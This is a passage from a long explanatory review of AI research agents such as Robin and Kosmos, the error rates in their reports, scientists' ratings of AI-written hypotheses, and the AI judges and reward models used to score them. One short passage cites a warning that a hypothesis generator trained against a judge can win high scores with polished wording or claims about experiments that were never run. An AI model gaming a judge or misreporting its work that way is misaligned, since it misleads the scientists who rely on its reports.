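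Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a long report on each, and the language-model judge compared the drugs in pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so Robin picked 300 at random and used the outcomes to estimate a strength *s* for each drug:

P(drug i beats drug j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Like Co-Scientist's Elo ratings, these strengths reflect only which drugs won their comparisons. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. Some of that agreement is by design, because Ghareeb and colleagues had another model write the judge's instructions based on experts' choices. The experts were also an inconsistent standard. When they saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the judge and 50 percent expected by chance.

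The researchers tested the top five entries on the list. They treated a line of human retinal cells with each drug for an hour, then added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Three hours later they measured the glow in each cell. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which the epithelium normally swallows, but the researchers used *E. coli* beads because those were available.

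Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, wrote code to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and compared each drug with the solvent alone. It found that phagocytosis increased with Y-27632, a compound that inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. One of the papers in Robin's literature search had already reported this effect in retinal cells from human donors, so the first round mostly confirmed something known. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, the new idea was to use this effect of ROCK inhibitors to treat the dry form of the disease.

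Next, Robin proposed measuring how Y-27632 changes gene activity in cells. People ran the experiment and did the initial data processing, and Finch compared the treated cells with untreated ones. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, had tripled. This suggests that the drug also helps cells dispose of what they swallow. The explanation came after the data, so it is a new abduction that needs its own test, such as switching off ABCA1 to see whether disposal slows. Ghareeb and colleagues note that anything that increases phagocytosis might change the same genes.

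Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists KL001 as a second hit.

### Finch's figure and the human analyst's

Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold. A human analyst who used the same data got 1.75-fold. Both concluded that the drug works in this test, but their estimates of its effect differed more than fourfold. The analyst had also subtracted background glow, but there was too little of it to explain the difference, and the main text of the preprint gives no other explanation.

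Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026) quotes a figure of 1.89-fold from the published paper, close to the human analyst's, and reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions from the raw data. This suggests the effect was real. But induction also involves judging how strong the evidence is, and a laboratory deciding whether to pay for animal studies would treat a 7.5-fold effect very differently from a 1.75-fold one.

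Finch can produce different results from the same data and instructions, so Robin can run it ten times and combine the answers. If each run had an independent 20 percent chance of a particular mistake, six or more of the ten would make it less than 1 percent of the time. But when the runs use the same model and prompt, their mistakes may not be independent, and all ten can give the same wrong answer. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by experts in the field, so people contribute to the induction before Finch analyzes any data.

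### What the ripasudil result establishes

The experiments showed that ripasudil makes one line of retinal cells engulf more beads over a few hours. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the published study adds some validation in primary human retinal cells, which come from tissue instead of a long-established line.

However, the laboratory tested only Robin's claim about the drug, not its claim that poor phagocytosis causes the disease. Ripasudil could do everything Robin predicted in a dish and still not save anyone's sight. Expecting it to help patients also requires assuming that cells treat fragments of light-sensing cells like bacterial beads, and that enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye.

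Ripasudil may not be better than Y-27632. The researchers used each drug at the highest dose they found in the literature, which for ripasudil was 100 micromolar, five times the concentration of Y-27632. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

Clinical Laboratory International also cites the researchers' estimate that Robin cuts the thinking in a cycle of discovery, excluding laboratory work, from 872–937 hours to under two hours. The amount of thinking saved is hard to judge if someone must check a result that could be off by a factor of four.

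In commentary described in the same article, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observes that Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls their hypotheses "largely straightforward". Both descriptions seem right, but recombining facts can be valuable. Researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts, and Ghareeb and colleagues point out that its ability to protect hearing follows directly from that action, but no one noticed until a mass screening of drugs ten years later.

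### Kosmos runs the whole cycle on one dataset

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of FutureHouse. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, such as explaining why one kind of brain cell is especially vulnerable to ageing. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that analyse the data or search the literature. It then adds summaries of their findings to a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The final reports link each statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

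In the brain-cell study, Kosmos returned to abduction after a prediction failed. It found that the activity of a gene called Atp10a declines with age in the vulnerable cells of mice. The gene makes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos considered whether other flippases might compensate for the loss, but nine of them had declined too. It then proposed that the fats end up on the outside, where they act as an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells. If so, the genes that these immune cells use to detect and swallow such targets should be more active, and they were.

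This is a complete pass through Peirce's stages and part of a second, but every step used the same data, which was also the problem with HLER's questions. The researchers therefore checked the finding in another group's mouse data, where the changes went in the same direction but were smaller. They also found a similar trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. These checks make the decline in flippase activity much more credible, but they don't establish that immune cells eat the neurons, because nobody in the study measured the signal on the cell surface or watched a cell disappear.

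### Accuracy by type of statement

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. Overall accuracy was 79.4 percent, but it varied greatly by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy | How the scientists judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Repeated the analysis without seeing Kosmos's code |
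| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Searched for published support |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Asked whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the facts given with it were correct |

Synthesis statements are interpretations of the findings, so they combine induction with some new abduction. They were supported least often, even though their test was the easiest to pass. A judge had to assume that the underlying findings were right, and could mark an interpretation as supported if it was a reasonable inference, even if it later turned out to be false. If a conclusion rests on one statement of each type and their errors are independent, then by these figures all three would be supported only 41 percent of the time.

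With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 percent. Statements from the same report may also share a mistake. Still, the gap between data analysis and synthesis is probably too large to be chance.

One of the refuted interpretations came from a study of mice in a cold, torpor-like state. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of a class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice that the researchers kept warm. Kosmos took this as evidence that the membranes had adapted to the cold. The judge objected that the difference was small and that the untreated mice, at 30.6 percent, didn't differ significantly from either group. Kosmos had the numbers right but read too much into them. Mitchener and colleagues say that it often makes excessively strong claims and confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

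The data analyses contained more ordinary errors. In the same study, an agent mixed up the values for some of the mice and reported a strong correlation that didn't exist. A scientist can catch this by repeating the analysis, but almost certainly not by reading only the report.

The table is less informative about deduction, because a data statement counts as accurate if another scientist can reproduce the result, even if the analysis was the wrong test of the hypothesis. In the torpor study, Kosmos proposed that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out the rival explanation, that the brains were making new ones, it checked whether the amounts of finished blocks rose and fell with the amounts of raw material. They didn't, so Kosmos rejected that explanation. But a measurement at one moment can't show how fast a process is running, just as the depth of water in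 a bath doesn't show how far the tap is open. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the rejection wasn't definitive.

A study of heart scarring shows the same contrast between calculating and explaining. Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins that may affect scarring, and 31 were on both lists. Kosmos then suggested how a genetic variant might alter one of the proteins, by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but the databases of predicted binding sites list none at that position.

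Synthesis statements made up 19 percent of the sample but contained 8 of its 21 errors, or 38 percent. The judges could assess these statements by reading, without rerunning any code. A scientist with only an afternoon to check a report should therefore probably start with them, though she would still miss the mixed-up mice. A typical report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, so at the measured error rate it would contain 15 to 20 errors. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably identify them.

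### The column that Kosmos ignored

Science and Technology Daily's *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (2026) describes a case where a scientist did step in. A molecular geneticist at Stanford gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before.

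The newspaper cites no paper or interview for this story, and there seems to be no earlier account, so the details are uncertain. But the mistake is plausible, and the accuracy figures would not reveal a mistake of this kind. Every calculation on the pooled regions could have been correct, and another scientist repeating it would have got the same numbers. The geneticist noticed the omission because she knew what the column meant. In the version of Kosmos that Mitchener and colleagues describe, she could have corrected it only between runs.

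People had built a similar correction into one of the published studies. In the instructions for an analysis of solar cells, they warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated a measure of the cells' performance, and told it to prefer the values in a summary table. The run was automatic, but it benefited from someone having caught the earlier mistake.

### Whether people must stay in the loop

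*Nature*'s editorial accompanying the Robin and Co-Scientist papers is titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, according to Nature Asia. The developers don't openly disagree, and both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop, though this could mean anything from choosing each experiment to reading the final report.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that AI systems are already useful collaborators. Their objection is to leaving the whole cycle to them in the natural sciences, where tests are slow and the results need interpreting. They give four reasons:

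- AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure.
- Published papers leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge of the laboratory.
- Training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus.
- Most benchmarks test single predictions and include no feedback from physical experiments.

For the third reason, they asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two scientific fields. The models' answers converged, even on open-ended questions. If this holds more widely, asking a second model for explanations the first missed is a weaker precaution for intelligence analysis and medicine than it seemed, because the second may miss the same ones. It would also strengthen the case for having a person write down her own ideas first.

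Bisht and colleagues go further and call these shortcomings inherent in how developers train and use current systems. The argument about missing failures doesn't support that very well, because they cite a study in which a program trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better chemical reactions than experienced chemists did. This suggests that laboratories could fill the gap by recording their failures. They also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding, but human scientists were hostile to it for years as well. Bisht and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that researchers still chose the problem, provided the data and defined success in the cases that people cite as autonomous discovery, including Robin's.

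Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study the person and the agent together, because most current systems, including Kosmos, involve people only in setting goals and checking finished work. To see whether an agent would ask for help, they gave one based on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks, each going from an idea to a written report.

| What the agent could do | Questions it asked | Score |
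|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 0 | 0.39 |
| Could ask, with encouragement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Had to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The middle row shows that when the agent lacked something important, it generally made an assumption and carried on. A scientist who waits for such an agent to consult her may therefore never learn of an auxiliary assumption that she could have quickly corrected.

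In the last row, nobody answered the agent's 92 questions; it received an automatic message telling it to continue. The lower score therefore doesn't show that asking people makes the work worse. It may show only that pointless interruptions are harmful. The test also used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and only ten tasks. A useful follow-up would have scientists answer the questions, and would compare the improvement in the results with the time they spent.

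*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) argues for more automation. In mathematics, a program can check candidate solutions very easily, so it can generate and test huge numbers of them. Biological tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. The authors want AI systems that can learn from such results over days or months and keep reviewing their hypotheses as evidence arrives. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis it tested.

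So even this version of a closed loop has people in it, and the disagreement is about which decisions they should keep. Kosmos did most of its calculations well and its interpretations much less well, so a scientist's time is probably better spent on what the results mean than on approving each step. She also needs to be there at the start, since a misunderstood data column can affect everything that follows. Better models may produce fewer bad interpretations, and it would be worth repeating the 102-statement test with each new version to see whether the gap between calculation and interpretation closes.

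### Records of who proposed what

A log of an AI system's work can still give the wrong impression of where an idea came from. In a study of type 2 diabetes, Kosmos ranked genetic variants by how likely each was to protect against the disease:

score = probability that the variant is causal × (1 + agreement between types of data + experimental evidence)

Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos developed this ranking "without explicit instruction". But in the objective they gave it, they asked for a ranking based on agreement between types of data, experimental evidence and the probability of causality, among other things. Kosmos chose how to combine these criteria, which people had supplied. Readers can check this because the researchers published the full objective, which is a good reason for others to publish theirs.

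Mitchener and colleagues report that the top fifth of variants had support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method, 3.3 times as often as the bottom fifth, and take this as confirmation of the ranking. This is a weak check because the published formula gives a variant an extra point for having that support, so high-scoring variants would tend to have more of it even if the ranking were otherwise useless.

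*Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and agents work together in science, recommends that evaluations of exploratory research trace assumptions and the origins of ideas. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository in which researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. This would help enforce Peirce's rule about choosing the hypothesis beforehand. Each entry would show when a hypothesis was registered, but to show who thought of it, the entry would also need to include the instructions that people gave the system.

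Suppose a company announces that its agents searched DNA databases and found a new kind of enzyme. A university team replies that it had already made the discovery and described it to the company's model while drafting an unpublished paper.

The idea could have reached the agents through those conversations. The company's staff could also have directed the agents towards such an enzyme without seeing the conversations. Or the two groups could have made the discovery independently, which happens often enough in science without AI.

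The company could clear up much of this by publishing the dated instructions its staff gave the agents. If the staff had already described the features that make the enzyme unusual, people supplied the guiding idea, wherever they got it. If the staff asked only for something new and interesting, the agents deserve more of the credit. Comparing the instructions with the university team's dated notes would show who had the idea first, but not whether one group got it from the other.

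## Thousands of scientists judge hypotheses written by AI

The teams behind Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos each tested a small number of hypotheses, usually after experts had picked the most promising ones. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a much wider sample in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers, then asked the papers' authors to rate them. The models did the abduction, and the scientists said which hypotheses they would pursue. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the models or the scientists were right.

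### How the survey worked

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal publishes them. About 68 percent were in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in the social sciences and 3 percent in chemistry. They avoided the main preprint server for computing and mathematics because developers commonly train models on its papers, so a model might have memorized an author's hypothesis.

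For each paper, a language model extracted the authors' hypotheses and wrote a short background ending in the puzzle. A program discarded any background with a sentence that closely resembled the authors' answer. Each of the 26 models then proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten fruit flies' lives. The authors thought the effect depended on how much protein the flies ate. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed that the bacteria shorten life by damaging the gut lining.

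Each author received five AI hypotheses about her own puzzle. She rated each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true from 1 to 9, and how likely she would be to study it in a new paper from 1 to 7. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those gave the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

That is a response rate of 6 percent. The respondents resembled the other scientists in age, publications, citations and previous work with AI. But Bao and colleagues couldn't compare the two groups' opinions of AI, which seem the most likely source of bias.

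The authors were well-informed judges, but they had already seen the results of their own studies. That should make their probability ratings more accurate than an outsider's, but also more favorable to explanations like their own. They also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which might have been difficult to hide. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI agents' ideas with human research, reviewers flagged 86 percent of the agents' proposals as AI-generated, along with 39 percent of the human papers.

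### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A substantive null hypothesis is a researcher's prediction that an effect or difference is absent, whereas POPPER sets up null hypotheses to try to refute them. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the human researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change their feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings come from stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more of the other side would reduce hostility. The hypothesis from OpenAI's o3 was that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

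Human authors stated a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6 percent of the papers where the human authors proposed one, no model did. Neither giving the models the paper's whole introduction nor letting an agent search the web closed the gap. The researchers also published counts for a random sample of 10,000 papers, and some of those counts appear below.

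| Source | Papers with a substantive null, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 2 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 1 |

In Bao and colleagues' counts, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, propose nulls least often, and two fairly small models come closest to the human rate. This is evidence against their suggestion that reasoning may help models propose nulls.

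Leaving "no effect" out of the hypothesis set can lead to a poorly designed study. To support a prediction of no effect, a researcher must say beforehand how small an effect she would count as none, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Bao and colleagues did this when they asked whether scientists who had worked more with AI were keener on AI hypotheses. They counted any difference below 0.192 points on the seven-point scale as no effect. Their estimate was −0.007, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.031 to 0.018. The whole interval is well within that limit, which is good evidence that experience with AI made no important difference.

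The models may rarely predict null results because journals rarely publish them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when others repeat the work. If the literature presents 92 percent as successful and only 36 percent are true or hold up, the gap is 56 percentage points. A model trained on that literature would learn that predictions of an effect nearly always succeed.

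The instructions may also have discouraged null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues asked the models for "publishable, novel" hypotheses, and a model that has learned how rarely journals publish null results might leave them out. Their checks varied the background text and the type of model, but not this wording. Rerunning the test with instructions that explicitly invite predictions of no effect would show whether the models are unable to propose null hypotheses or just less likely to under the original wording. In the meantime, a scientist who uses a model to list explanations can add "no effect" herself.

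The human figure may overstate how often people predict a null result before they see any data. Authors write their papers after the results are in, and some may present an unexpected null result as if they had predicted it. Even at face value, the human rate is about one paper in 125, so people rarely predict null results either.

The models did better on variety. Hypotheses from reasoning models were about as diverse as those from human authors, while hypotheses from the other models clustered together. Bao and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, which handle negation poorly, as they do in Pareschi's system. A set of hypotheses can therefore score as diverse as the human set without containing any nulls.

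Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing probably doesn't explain it. Scientists might be using AI to choose their hypotheses, or they might be moving towards larger datasets, in which non-significant results are rarer.

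### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, each extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Suppose a scientist gives one hypothesis 7 for probability and 4 for novelty, and another 4 for probability and 7 for novelty. If the two are otherwise equal, her willingness to pursue the first should be about 0.57 points higher.

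Preferring probable ideas is sensible for someone with two years of funding and a costly experiment to run. The preference was stronger in biology and medicine than in the social sciences, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments. But if every laboratory chooses this way, a surprising but true hypothesis may go untested for a long time.

Scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, an increase of 0.1 was associated with willingness about 0.13 points higher, even among hypotheses with the same ratings. It was also associated with a probability rating about 0.34 points higher and a novelty rating about 0.32 points lower. Vanity could explain this preference, but scientists may have good evidence for their own explanations, and they already have the equipment and skills to study similar ones.

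Senior scientists rated the hypotheses much as their junior colleagues did but were less willing to pursue them. The difference in willingness between the least and most cited scientists in a field was only 0.16 points on average. In a model that lets the effect differ by field, the difference is 0.51 points in the social sciences, 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology, so the reluctance is mostly among senior social scientists.

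This finding may not be specific to AI. Senior scientists often have full research programmes and less room for anyone else's ideas. Every hypothesis in the survey came from a model, so nobody knows whether the same people would have been keener on a colleague's suggestions. Mixing in some human hypotheses, without saying which were which, would have helped to settle this.

What people say in a survey that they are willing to do also differs from what they do at work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. When scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked the model what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Scientists therefore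 already use the model to judge hypotheses as well as to propose them.

### AI models as judges of hypotheses

Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating scales as the scientists. None of the models' ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, a level that accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation. The models gave nearly everything a score somewhat above the middle, whereas scientists were often harsh. Telling the models to use extreme scores where appropriate barely helped. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports the same leniency, with models tending to avoid the verdict "not novel" and to look for some novelty even where there is none.

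The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 with DeepSeek R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated both sets about equally for feasibility and probability. The authors did not rate their own hypotheses in the survey, so the survey can't show that the judges were wrong. But the comparison may have been unfair to the authors, because the judges assessed novelty against background taken from the author's introduction. A good introduction leads up to the author's hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis look less surprising.

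*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares language models with human experts as judges of research questions. The models consistently rated AI-written questions as highly novel, but experts in the field preferred questions based on the authors' own papers. Many of the AI questions were narrow or stayed close to their source, and the AI judges often missed this unless asked about it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a similar result at a later stage of research. In a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, the agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work.

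Newer AI judges agree with experts much better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with theirs at 0.59, so the ceiling of 0.35 no longer holds for the best models. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. However, AI systems had produced all 72 ideas, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would favour AI ideas over human ones. The model also did less well on soundness, which is probably the criterion that a scientist choosing what to test cares about most. The experts agreed with each other least on soundness.

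AI judges can also be unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt swing the accuracy of AI novelty judgments, especially when AI-generated ideas are among those compared. Giving the judge access to the literature or more time to reason was of limited help. Co-Scientist's tournament relies on many such comparisons, so it would be worth repeating it with reworded instructions to see whether the same hypotheses win.

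### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge, a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to answers people prefer. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and showed it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model scores each hypothesis, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that the scientist prefers the higher-scoring one. This is the formula Robin used to rank drugs, with each score corresponding to the logarithm of a drug's strength, so a lead of one point means a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' preferences. They also added a margin, so that the model had to separate hypotheses rated 8 and 3 more widely than hypotheses rated 6 and 5.

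The table shows how often different judges agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was better. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
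| New reward model for all fields (range across four fields) | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| New reward model for biology, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

The figures below 50 percent probably come from ties, because a judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 can't match a scientist who preferred one of them.

Bao and colleagues report a gain of up to 27 percent, or 14 percentage points on average, over the strongest existing judges that score each hypothesis separately. The general model is only one or two points better on novelty than o4-mini Deep Research when the latter compares the two hypotheses directly. But the general model is more stable, because it scores one hypothesis at a time. The direct judges changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which one was worse.

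The new model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, while the published prompt for direct comparison does not. Since scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, the model could do fairly well just by measuring how similar each hypothesis is to the scientist's own. Testing a simple rule that ranks hypotheses by this similarity would show how much of the gain it explains.

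The researchers compared the reward model with reviewers at 46 conferences, mostly in computing, who agreed 61 percent of the time about which of two papers was better. The model scored higher, but the tasks are too different to conclude that it judges hypotheses better than a second scientist would. A fairer test would have two experts rate the same AI hypotheses, then compare how often they agree with each other with how often the model agrees with them.

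Training a hypothesis generator to score well with such a judge is risky. *TIGER* (2026), which trains models on one researcher's taste, warns that a generator can get high scores with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody ran. Changing the source of the ratings doesn't remove this risk. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains its judge on citations instead of experts' ratings, which gives it far more data. But citations measure attention, and a false hypothesis can attract a lot of attention.

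### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Ratings are useful for choosing hypotheses only if highly rated ideas turn out better. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this for research on language technology in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 experienced researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic of their choice, without saying where it came from. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiment but not the method.

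In an earlier study, reviewers scored the ideas as written proposals. In this one, 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
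| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure once the projects were finished. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, the human ideas did significantly better on everything except novelty. But four or five reviewers scored each project, so the reviews aren't independent. It is better here to count each idea once, and then none of the final differences is significant.

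Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. People spent less time carrying them out, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers found the code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas, but no human ones, called for evaluations by people such as native speakers that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

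A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and often assumed that it would. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method had barely beaten a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

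For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a finished project. AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated somewhat less exciting once finished. This is a problem for any judge trained to imitate experts' first impressions. Bao and colleagues' scientists might predict success better because they knew their puzzles firsthand, but nobody has tested their ratings against experimental results. The execution study was also small, covered only new ways of prompting language models, and used AI ideas from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

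### Training on results instead of opinions

If experts' ratings predict results poorly, a judge could learn from the results directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers and recorded how well each idea had worked. A system based on GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 such pairs, picked the more successful language-technology idea 64.4 percent of the time and beat a panel of human experts by a large margin. In neuroscience, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) had already found that models predicted the results of experiments better than experts did.

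So a model's low correlation with experts isn't always a fault, because the experts may be wrong. But papers mostly report ideas that worked at least moderately well, so these tests can't show how a model would handle a list of mostly bad ones.

Forecasts from study plans avoid some of this problem, because researchers register a plan before they know the outcome. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models to predict effects from such plans without internet access. It concludes that the forecasts are already useful, and that the models' stated uncertainty is greater for effects that are harder to predict. Scientists could use such forecasts to decide which hypotheses to test first. They would still have to run the tests, because a forecast draws on past research and is probably least reliable for the most unusual ideas.

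In computing, researchers can run every experiment instead of forecasting the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a model's ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that such a program successfully ran over 90 percent of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models in one setting. Automation removes the 103 hours of human work per idea, but only where an experiment consists of running code.

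Si, Yang and colleagues then tried two ways of learning from the results. In the first, an evolutionary search, the model kept revising its most successful ideas. The search found some good methods but usually stopped improving early. In the second, they trained the model by rewarding it for ideas that worked. This improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably earned a reward. The scientists in Bao's survey also preferred the safer hypothesis. A laboratory that wants surprising discoveries may need to set aside part of its budget for ideas that both its scientists and its models rate as unlikely to succeed.

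## Twenty-five models and 73 researchers build and revise theories

In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists only rated hypotheses that models had proposed. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on the same tasks and checks their predictions against data. Thirteen professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models each proposed a theory, predicted what an analysis of the data would find, and revised the theory after seeing the results. Each contributor worked alone, so the study doesn't test mixed teams.

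### The questions and the answer key

The contributors had to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others don't. They received a list of 13 features that the researchers had recorded for each paper, including whether the paper's journal was in the social sciences, the estimated share of women among its authors, and how often the news had mentioned inequality in the previous three years. For each kind of inequality, contributors picked the five features they thought would best predict whether a paper discussed it, and said whether each association would be positive or negative. They also wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew it as a diagram.

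They then picked three interactions, cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, news coverage of inequality might prompt social scientists to write about it but have no effect on engineers.

The answer key came from random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Li and colleagues fitted 1,000 of them to different subsamples of the papers, and kept the five features and three interactions that most often ranked among the strongest predictors. A second method, logistic regression, gave the direction of each association. The scoring rule amounts to this:

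score = (picks with the right direction − picks with the wrong direction) / number of picks

A pick that isn't in the answer key counts as zero. Scores therefore run from −1 to 1, and random guessing averages 0.

For racial inequality, the five features in the key, all with positive associations, were a social science journal and higher values for women authors, Black authors, Asian authors and authors from racially diverse countries. Suppose a scientist picks social science, women authors and Black authors, all as positive, plus two features that aren't in the key. She scores 3/5, or 0.6. If she had expected women authors to make papers on racial inequality less likely, she would have scored (2 − 1)/5, or 0.2.

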